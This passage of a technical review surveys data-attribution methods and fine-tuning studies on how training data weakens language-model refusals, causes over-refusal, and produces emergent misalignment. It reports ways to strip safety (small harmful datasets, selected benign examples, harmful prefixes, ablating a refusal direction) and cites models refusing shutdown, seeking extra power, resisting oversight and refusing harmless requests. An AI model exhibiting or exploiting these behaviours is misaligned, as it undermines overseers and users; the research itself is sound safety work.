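Each of the two gradients costs about as much as one training step on one text. The curvature is the hard part. For a model with 52 billion parameters, *H* has about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to language models of this size. Their approximation, EK-FAC, simplifies the curvature in four steps:

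1. Replace *H* with a related matrix that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, so that no direction has negative curvature. Add a small constant λ, the damping, to every direction so that the inverse exists.
2. Ignore all curvature between parameters in different layers.
3. Within a layer with *M* inputs and *P* outputs, build the curvature from one *M* × *M* matrix and one *P* × *P* matrix. If *M* and *P* are both 1,000, this takes two million numbers instead of a trillion.
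4. Measure again how sharply the loss curves along each of the directions that these two matrices define.

Multiplying the gradient of the behavior score by the inverse curvature before combining the result with the gradient of each training text also saves time, because the multiplication is needed only once per score. Dozens of behavior scores can share the same training gradients.

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, using only the parameters in the feed-forward layers. They scanned about five million training sequences and found that, for most of the answers they examined, the top 500 influence scores roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the score divides the number of sequences above it by the same factor. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent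 of all positive influence, depending on the answer.

Even so, no answer came from just a few texts. A score of 1 means adding one copy of a sequence should raise the log-probability of the answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers in the main plot had a sequence with a score above 1. If these scores are right, deleting a few documents would barely weaken such a behavior, but filtering out the highest-scoring 1 percent of sequences could weaken it substantially.

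The influential texts also changed with the size of the model. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short phrases with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene about a ship's lonely computer, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. A list of influential documents made with a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one.

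### The dispute over whether the scores predict retraining

Large networks rarely reach the unique minimum that the formula assumes. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the scores therefore approximate how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit one document better or worse, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. A model that never saw the document could be quite different from the adjusted one, because later training may have built on what the original model learned from the document. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this kind of adjustment instead. EK-FAC matched the results better than a plain product of gradients did, which suggests that the curvature correction improves the estimates.

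Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, ran a more practical test. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. They checked how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful answer was one of the 20 harmful ones. The table gives the percentages for Llama 2. DataInf and LiSSA are two ways of approximating the curvature correction. The similarity method compares the model's internal activations on two texts without using gradients.

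| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients without curvature | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 |
| Similarity of activations | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

In the last column, a random pick would be right 8 percent of the time, so a result of 0.1 or 0.3 percent is far worse than chance. These methods must systematically rank some of the harmless examples too high. When the model gave instructions for insider trading, DataInf ranked a text about recycling paper as the most influential. On the other model, Mistral, the three gradient methods found a harmful example 10 to 21 percent of the time in the 8 percent mixture, compared with 96 percent for similarity.

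Finding harmful examples differs slightly from predicting the effect of retraining. The 20 harmful examples may act like near-copies of one another, so a correct influence score for each would be small. That hardly explains why a text on recycling ranked first. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples each method selected. In two of three tasks, models trained on the gradient methods' selections did worse than those trained on the similarity method's.

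One proposed cause is the damping term, λ*I*. Most directions in a fine-tuned model have almost no curvature, so *H* + λ*I* is nearly the same as λ*I* and the correction does little. This would explain why methods with and without it often scored alike. But the correction matters most in the few directions with high curvature. With λ = 0.1, the inverse of *H* + λ*I* multiplies a flat direction by 10 and a direction with curvature 10 by about 0.1. A second proposed cause is that gradients fluctuate near the end of fine-tuning, which makes the scores depend on when training stops.

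The third proposed cause is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 whether the examples were harmless or harmful, but its rate of harmful answers rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless examples and by almost 91 points with the harmful ones. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because their formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the behavior score, so two changes of equal length can have very different effects.

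### Differentiating the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) answers the objection better because it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and treats the entire training run as a function that turns these weights into a behavior score. It then calculates the exact derivative of the score with respect to each weight. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, it adds up the derivatives for that set and reverses the sign.

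A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the difference. Start at θ = 0 and train on the numbers 4 and 8, one step each, with each step moving θ halfway to the number. θ goes first to 2 and then to 5. Without the first step it would end at 4, so training on the 4 raised the result by 1. The classical formula gets the sign wrong because it uses the minimum of the loss, which is the mean, 6, and including the 4 lowers the mean. Differentiating through the two steps gives the correct effect of each number, 1 for the 4 and 3 for the 8. But subtracting both effects from 5 predicts that θ would be 1 without either step, when it would be 0, because even exact derivatives miss the interaction between the two examples.

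The calculation runs backward from the last training step to the first and needs the state of the model at every step. Storing all these states would take far too much memory. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and repeats parts of the training run to recover the others. The user chooses a number *k*. For a training run of *T* steps, REPLAY stores about *k* log<sub>*k*</sub> *T* states and takes about 1 + log<sub>*k*</sub> *T* times as many steps as training. With 1,024 training steps, it stores 64 states and takes three times as many steps if *k* = 32, or stores 20 states and takes eleven times as many steps if *k* = 2.

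Estimating sensitivity with derivatives works only if the result of training varies smoothly with the weights on the training examples. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often gave infinite or useless derivatives, so they had to modify them first. Ilyas and Engstrom report a simple alternative in which they train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The derivatives then omit the effect of the data used in those first steps.

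To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model on the rest, and compared the predicted and actual losses on test examples. With 1 percent of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best older methods, including EK-FAC, reached 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma.

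The test may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. It keeps the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so runs differ only because of the removed examples. The older methods are designed to predict the average over many runs with different random choices, and a behavior rate is strictly defined as this kind of average. A developer can also get that average from MAGIC, but only by repeating the calculation for several runs.

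Each score takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. A refusal score that averages over 200 requests still needs only one such calculation, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The amount of computation becomes a problem when someone wants separate results for each request. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce it by running REPLAY on a few weighted mixtures of the test items and then estimating each item's derivatives from the results. They tested this with 500 items on an image classifier and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 pieces of children's stories. The table shows the average correlation with actual retraining.

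| Model and share of data removed | 50 replays | 100 replays | 500 replays (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| Language model, 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.996 |
| Image classifier, 1% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Image classifier, 5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

A tenfold saving therefore reduces the correlation by more than half. The exact derivatives for the image classifier became less accurate as more data were removed, but those for the language model did not. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions got worse when they removed up to 20 percent of the data.

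These experiments show that slopes can predict the results of retraining very well, and that the older methods failed largely because they approximated the slopes badly. But they only removed training examples at random. An attacker or a filter selects examples whose effects add up, so the model changes more and a linear prediction is less likely to be accurate. The experiments also tested predictions of loss on individual test items rather than refusal rates, and for language models they covered only fine-tuning.

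### Susceptibilities

Another way to avoid the inverse curvature is to look at many models close to the trained one. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, mix a share *h* of new data *q′* into the original data *q* and consider the average of some quantity φ over nearby models, with more weight on models that have a lower loss. The susceptibility is the derivative of this average with respect to *h*, apart from a constant:

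$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_{h}\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

Here *n* is the number of data points, β sets how strongly the average favors models with a low loss, and Δ*L* is a model's loss on the new data minus its loss on the original data. The second equality makes the method practical because researchers can use it to calculate the effect of mixing in new data from models sampled with the original data alone. The new data only shifts weight toward the models that already predict it well. To get these samples, researchers continue training with added random noise and a pull back toward the trained parameters.

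For example, let φ be the refusal rate and let the new data be harmful. Suppose four sampled models have refusal rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and Δ*L* values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the models that predict the harmful text best refuse least. The covariance is 0.0125, so χ is −0.0125. If *n*β is 100, the average refusal rate initially falls by about 0.0125 for each percentage point of harmful data. This estimate depends on β and the strength of the pull, both of which the researcher chooses.

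So far, researchers have mostly applied susceptibilities to the internal parts of models. *Patterning* (2026) presents them as a way to measure how a model's structure responds to a shift in its data. Baker and colleagues studied a transformer, the standard type of language model, with only three million parameters. Their φ was the change in loss when only one attention head varied. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The results separated the heads that continue repeated patterns from the others. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 words in context in a model with 14 million parameters. They found 510 clusters with recognizable themes, such as the starts of sentences or brackets in functions, which remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

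The method also runs on larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes susceptibility estimates for Gemma 2 9B as part of an attempt to remove biases from reward models. A closely related method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also replaces the inverse curvature with a covariance. It scales to billions of parameters and matches the best classical influence functions, but this is weak evidence of accuracy if the classical scores predict retraining as poorly as they did for Gemma-2B. Although φ can be any behavior, the measurements on attention heads do not show whether, for example, refusals are more sensitive than honesty.

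### Influence changes during training

All the scores from a finished model also don't account for when the model saw each example. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. Early on, the example of a dog helped it learn about sparrows, because the network was still learning to tell animals from plants. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example worsened its predictions about sparrows. Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern. Briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

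Similar changes appeared in Pythia, a family of open language models. Very early in training, learning to predict opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but later the two interfered with each other. The influence of repeated patterns on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps and peaked at around 30,000. In a separate small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight just as the relevant circuit began to form sped up the circuit's development much more than doing so earlier.

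A covariance can explain such peaks. When nearby models fall into two groups, with shares π and 1 − π of the weight, the covariance between the losses on two examples includes the term

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where Δ<sub>*i*</sub> and Δ<sub>*j*</sub> are the differences between the groups' average losses on the two examples. The factor π(1 − π) is largest when the groups have equal weight and close to zero when one of them has almost all of it. Influence is therefore strongest while the model is switching from one solution to another.

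A document with almost no influence on the finished model may have been decisive earlier in training, which complicates any attempt to rank training documents. Methods that follow the whole training run, such as MAGIC, account for the order of the data but add up the contributions from all steps. Lee and colleagues point out that in methods of this type, a document's early help and later harm can cancel out. The sum is the right number for estimating the effect of removing a document altogether, but it isn't enough for deciding when to show the model that document.

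### Replacing a test answer with a trait

Scores based on one fixed answer tend to favor training texts that share its wording, but a developer may want to know which texts make a model flattering in general. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the log-probability of the answer with a measure of the trait inside the model. Earlier research had found directions in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. If *v* is such a direction and *a*(*x*) is the activation at one layer for a text *x*, the new behavior score is the dot product *v* · *a*(*x*). The rest of the influence formula, including the EK-FAC estimate of curvature, stays the same.

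They also derive two shortcuts by leaving out the curvature and simplifying the gradients. The projection difference measures how much further the training answer lies along *v* than the answer the model would have given by itself. The vector filter uses only the training answer's position along *v*. Suppose one training answer measures 3.0 along the direction for malice and the model's own answer measures 2.8, while another training answer measures 1.5 and the model's own measures 0.1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher (1.4 versus 0.2), because the model would learn more from it.

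Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The four datasets contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions and faulty arithmetic, and half of the examples in each were harmless. The researchers ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned the model again. Another language model then rated the retrained model's answers for malice or flattery from 0 to 100.

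Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating in every setting. For malice in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets, and the shortcuts often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, about as long as with ordinary influence functions.

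This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible documents, because it includes retraining and measures a trait. But half of each dataset was harmful, and Li and colleagues also found that gradient methods did well with that mixture before the methods' accuracy collapsed at 8 percent. The results may not carry over to a corpus with one harmful document in a thousand. They also test whether the method ranks examples in a useful order, not whether it predicts the size of the change. The method also requires a direction for the trait, which may be hard to find if the model hardly shows the trait yet. Infusion, which uses influence estimates to make small edits to training documents, similarly works best on behaviors a model already has.

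### What the slopes can map

A sensitivity map is a table or model of how far each behavior moves for each kind and dose of training data. Gradient methods can fill in the slopes for many behaviors at once. For a map with 50 behaviors and 1,000 kinds of data, direct measurement takes about 1,000 training runs, one for each kind of data, because one model can be tested for all 50 behaviors. Exact derivatives take 50 replays, which use about as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs and cover every example in the training set. With only three kinds of data, direct measurement takes three runs and uses much less compute than exact derivatives. EK-FAC and the activation shortcuts use far less compute than either method, but they are better for choosing which experiments to run than for replacing them.

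None of these methods gives the dose at which a behavior flips. Suppose nearby models fall into a group that refuses and a group that complies, with 99 percent of the weight on the first. The factor π(1 − π) is then still close to zero, and the slope may show no sign of the coming change. Samples taken close to the trained model may not reach the second group. Calculating the slope at several doses could show where it becomes steeper, but this requires training a model at each dose, and it is then easier to measure the models' behavior rates directly.

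## Fine-tuning experiments on refusal

Researchers have directly measured refusals before and after fine-tuning since 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B, on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. After fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5.

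| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 88.8 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 87.0 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 80.0 |

Ten examples caused nearly all of the increase in GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers. In terms of the breakdown function, moving that rate by 0.87 takes at most ten added examples.

Ordinary instruction data weakened refusals too. After one pass through Alpaca, a large set of general instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher in this test because the system prompt was different. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rates to 23.9 and 12.1 percent. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

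The ten examples were the whole fine-tuning set, and the models went through them five times after all their other training. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ten harmful documents in a pretraining corpus, or ten harmful examples in a customer's file of 10,000. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. This halved the share of harmful examples, but unrelated data might weaken their effect much less than refusals do. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 did no better.

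### Which harmless examples do the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that weaken refusals most. They ranked the examples in Alpaca by similarity to a few harmful ones, using either gradients or the model's internal activations, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the top 100. They measured the attack success rate as the share of answers to 520 harmful requests that GPT-3.5 gave the worst score.

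The harmful response rate was 13.0 percent after training on 100 random examples, 66.5 percent with the gradient selection and 71.0 percent with the activation selection. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8 percent. On Dolly, the gradient selection had a larger effect than the activation selection, with rates of 53.3 and 31.8 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for random examples.

The selected examples looked harmless. Many asked for a list or had answers in bullet points, and others were arithmetic problems or unit conversions. These formats account for part of the effect, since 100 randomly chosen list examples gave 39.4 percent and 100 math examples gave 56.3 percent.

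The same 100 examples also weakened refusal in other models, but their advantage over random examples shrank from 58 percentage points on Llama-2-7B to 31 on Llama-3-8B and 15 on Gemma-7B. Random examples did more damage to those two models than to Llama-2-7B. The selected examples may also have suited Llama-2-7B because He and colleagues used that model to choose them.

### Results on newer models

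In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. The table shows the average harm score, from 1 to 5, on the set of 520 requests that He and colleagues used.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| He and colleagues' 100 examples | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

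On Llama-2-7B, the selected examples had produced average scores of 3.8 and 4.0. The graders and training settings differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Harmless data therefore affect these models much less than they affected Llama-2-7B, while harmful data still remove most refusals. Harmless data do still have some effect. On another set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.24 after training on the 100 examples, compared with 1.69 after training on ordinary Alpaca data.

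*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe, though fine-tuning on harmful data reduced safety more. Differences in training settings and test prompts may explain much of the disagreement between studies. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 100 random GSM8K examples, He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 41.0 percent. Another group used the same model and dataset with a different setup and test, and measured only 3.3 percent.

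Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 flattering answers mixed with 1,000 Alpaca examples. The models then refused much less often when the user pressed them to comply. However, flattery and refusal do not always change by similar amounts. In the largest model, a modified training method reduced the learned flattery by 62 percent but raised refusals of plain harmful requests by only 2.1 percent. All these recent tests used open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may respond differently.

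The measured attack success rate also depends on the grading method. In He and colleagues' experiment, after a model was trained on 100 harmful examples, a keyword search counted 95.3 percent of its answers as successful attacks, while a GPT-3.5 grader counted 65.8 percent. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), the number of refusals that keyword searches miss depends on the fine-tuned model's style.

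### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

Alignment training may change little more than the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. That share fell to 2.1 percent when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", so an apologetic opening was enough to make a model without safety training look safe. When they began the chat model's answers with harmful text, it gave a harmful answer about half the time.

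Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples changed its first few tokens most and raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six training steps. Another experiment tested whether the early tokens matter causally by limiting how far fine-tuning could shift the first five tokens while leaving the later ones much freer. With this limit, the attack success rate after training on the harmful examples was 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without it. On Gemma-1.1-7B, the rate was 1.9 percent with the limit and 81.6 percent without it.

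The limit also protected refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned to summarize dialogues, its attack success rate was 3.2 percent with the limit and 23.4 percent without it, and its summaries were almost as good. The limit reduced math accuracy more, from 41.7 percent to 37.4. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose such a limit, but anyone who has the model's parameters can train without it.

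The first-token account also fits the list examples, because an answer that starts with "1." does not start with an apology. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, add that stock wording makes refusals brittle. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". The gradient norm was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7.3 for a safe answer written for the specific request. The model apparently learns the refusal as a fixed string. A large gradient shows that the target text is far from what the model would normally write, but it does not show that the model will forget that text quickly.

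Refusals may also depend on only a few internal parts. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) confirmed in four models that suppressing one direction sharply increases harmful answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists similar findings for small groups of attention heads and neurons.

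In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of unsafe, incomplete or impossible requests. The activation directions for these kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any one of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of incomplete and impossible requests.

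These experiments edit the activations of a finished model, so they don't show that fine-tuning weakens refusals through the same directions. *RefusalGuard* provides more relevant evidence, because preserving the refusal-related structure during fine-tuning also preserved much more of the model's safety. The explanation based on internal directions is compatible with the one based on first tokens, since the internal direction may determine those tokens.

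Fine-tuning may leave a model's ability to recognize harm intact. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal that an answer was harmful grew clearer as the answer went on. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that models can retain this information even when they comply with harmful requests. If so, fine-tuning would damage the step from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

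A broader explanation is that any fine-tuning moves the parameters away from the region where the model is safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks this movement along directions associated with danger. As the slope formula implies, the direction of the movement matters as well as the distance. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' gradient method ranked as safest gave an attack success rate of 3.8 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the 100 it ranked as least safe. Li and colleagues' Llama 2 models moved equally far on harmless and harmful data, but with very different results. In the theoretical analysis in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), the loss of safety also depends on how similar the new data are to the safety data and on how sensitive the model is to small changes in its parameters.

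Wang, Hu and colleagues propose that the damage comes from training a model to answer requests it would have refused, even harmless ones. They compared four sets of 100 harmless requests that differed in how often the model refused them before training. As this rate rose from 6 to 88 percent, the harm score after fine-tuning rose from 1.07 to 2.03. But they trained only one model per set, and across nine other datasets the initial refusal rate hardly predicted the damage (rank correlation 0.10). The proposal also does not explain the damage from He and colleagues' examples, because Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2 percent of them before training.

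The first-token account has the strongest support, because protecting a few tokens prevented most of the loss. But it does not explain why some models lose much less than others. For example, ordinary fine-tuning barely affected Gemma-1.1, although that model also began nearly all its refusals with the same words.

### Over-refusal from stock phrases

A small amount of data can also make a model refuse too much. Safety fine-tuning can block over 95 percent of unsafe prompts but also leads models to refuse harmless ones, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced part of this problem to the stock sentence that opens a typical refusal. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 answers to harmful requests, with or without a sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help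 with that request" before the explanation.

Without the sentence, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 71 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 39 percent when the sentence was included. With the sentence, the model even declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Leaving it out raised compliance with harmful requests from 2 to 6 percent on one test but left it at 2 percent on another.

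In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the sentence only to the roughly 51 safety answers whose requests contained one chosen keyword. They tested 50 harmless requests for each of five keywords. The table shows the percentage the model answered. The last column averages the four models trained with the sentence on a different keyword's answers.

| Keyword in the request | No stock sentence | Sentence with this keyword | Sentence with another keyword |
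|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 70 | 83.0 |
| kill | 82 | 76 | 82.5 |
| money | 60 | 36 | 42.0 |
| steal | 64 | 52 | 65.5 |
| shoot | 88 | 72 | 88.5 |

Compliance fell by 6 to 24 percentage points for the chosen keyword, so the model still answered many of these requests. Only 6 points of the largest drop were specific to its keyword, "money", because compliance with "money" requests also fell to 42 percent when the model was trained on the sentence with any other keyword. Those 6 points are three of the 50 "money" requests and could be noise. But for all five keywords, compliance was lowest in the model trained on the sentence with that keyword. If the five results were independent, this pattern would occur by chance about once in 3,000 experiments.

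The 51 answers made up 4 percent of the fine-tuning set but 20 percent of its safety examples. The models had no earlier safety training to counteract them, so a chat model already trained on thousands of varied refusals might react less. The refusal wording may not be the main cause. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, without any refusal, lowered compliance with harmless requests from 71 to 44 percent. A fixed opening apparently encourages the model to respond to surface features of a request.

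### Changing the alignment training

If stock refusals are brittle, developers could instead train models on safe answers that address each request. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of response on pretrained models. They trained each model on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to an answer with a harm score of at least 3.

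| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Specific answers, before | Specific answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

The specific answers gave better results at both stages, with little effect on ordinary tasks. But only Llama-3-8B clearly retained more of its safety with them. In the other two models, the harmful rate rose by about as many points with specific answers as with stock refusals, so most of the specific answers' final advantage already existed before the extra fine-tuning. A version for preference training improved the final rates by only 2 to 4 points. All of these models still gave harmful answers to a large share of the requests after the extra fine-tuning.

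Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse even after starting a harmful answer, using 256 examples that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. The model then continued harmful openings 3 to 5 percent of the time, compared with 42 to 57 percent before. Its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Later fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened its safety less, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

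The technique can make a model more harmful if it has had no earlier safety training. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with stock refusals, the initial harmful rate fell from 23.9 to 15.7 percent in Mistral-7B but rose from 41.9 to 77.4 percent in Llama-3-8B. They suggest that training on answers containing unsafe text can itself lead a model to produce such text.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead divides preference training into stages. On average across three models, this suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. It also made the models more resistant to harmful openings.

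Coalson and Hong aim to give a model several independent internal mechanisms for refusal. They find a direction that controls refusal, block it, train the model to refuse without it, and then repeat the process with all the earlier directions blocked. Across six kinds of hostile prompts, the average attack success rate was 1.6 percent, at least 90 percent lower than for the original models. The trained models still answered 88.5 percent of harmless test prompts on average, more than models trained with other methods that resisted attacks well. The tests did not include further fine-tuning, which could still remove refusal by changing the parameters behind all of the directions.

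## Experiments that vary the share of harmful data and measure values

Narrowly harmful training data can change much more than refusals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes but did not mention them. Afterward the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice and asserting that AI should enslave humanity. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions Betley's group had selected for showing interesting behavior, but only 6 percent on 48 questions the group had chosen in advance.

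All the code in that training set was insecure. Real training data are mostly harmless, so it is more useful to vary the share of harmful examples and measure how much a model's values change.

### A dose series with a known margin of error

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sets of answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between sets from 0 to 100 percent, and the rest were correct. Kaplan raised the share by replacing correct answers with harmful answers to the same questions, so the size of the set and the amount of training stayed the same.

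Three sets of test questions measured dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as accepting correction or declining extra power. The first two sets have 30 questions each, with every question in six wordings. The self-interest set covers whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs, and the oversight set covers whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. The third set consists of 35 plainly harmful requests. Another language model sorted the answers, and a hedged answer counted as a failure in the first two sets. Kaplan compared each model with the one trained only on correct advice, not with the original, because correct advice alone also weakened refusals.

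To measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed, Kaplan first had every model answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5 percent level. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' word choice, while the grader contributed only 2 to 16 percent of the variance.

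The smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and a true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that to be significant 80 percent of the time. For self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points with Qwen's reasoning on and 8 points with it off. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, which is too coarse for a useful dose curve. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

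The table shows how many percentage points each rate moved in the harmful direction. "Medical advice" is the share of harmful answers to 240 medical questions that the models had not seen in training. Qwen has a feature that lets it write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. Llama has no such feature. Kaplan did not train Llama at the two lower doses.

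| Behavior | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Self-interest, Llama | | | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Oversight, Qwen, reasoning off | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 17.2 |
| Medical advice, Qwen, reasoning off | 8 | 25 | 42 | 51 | 54 |
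| Medical advice, Qwen, reasoning on | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

### A worked sensitivity map

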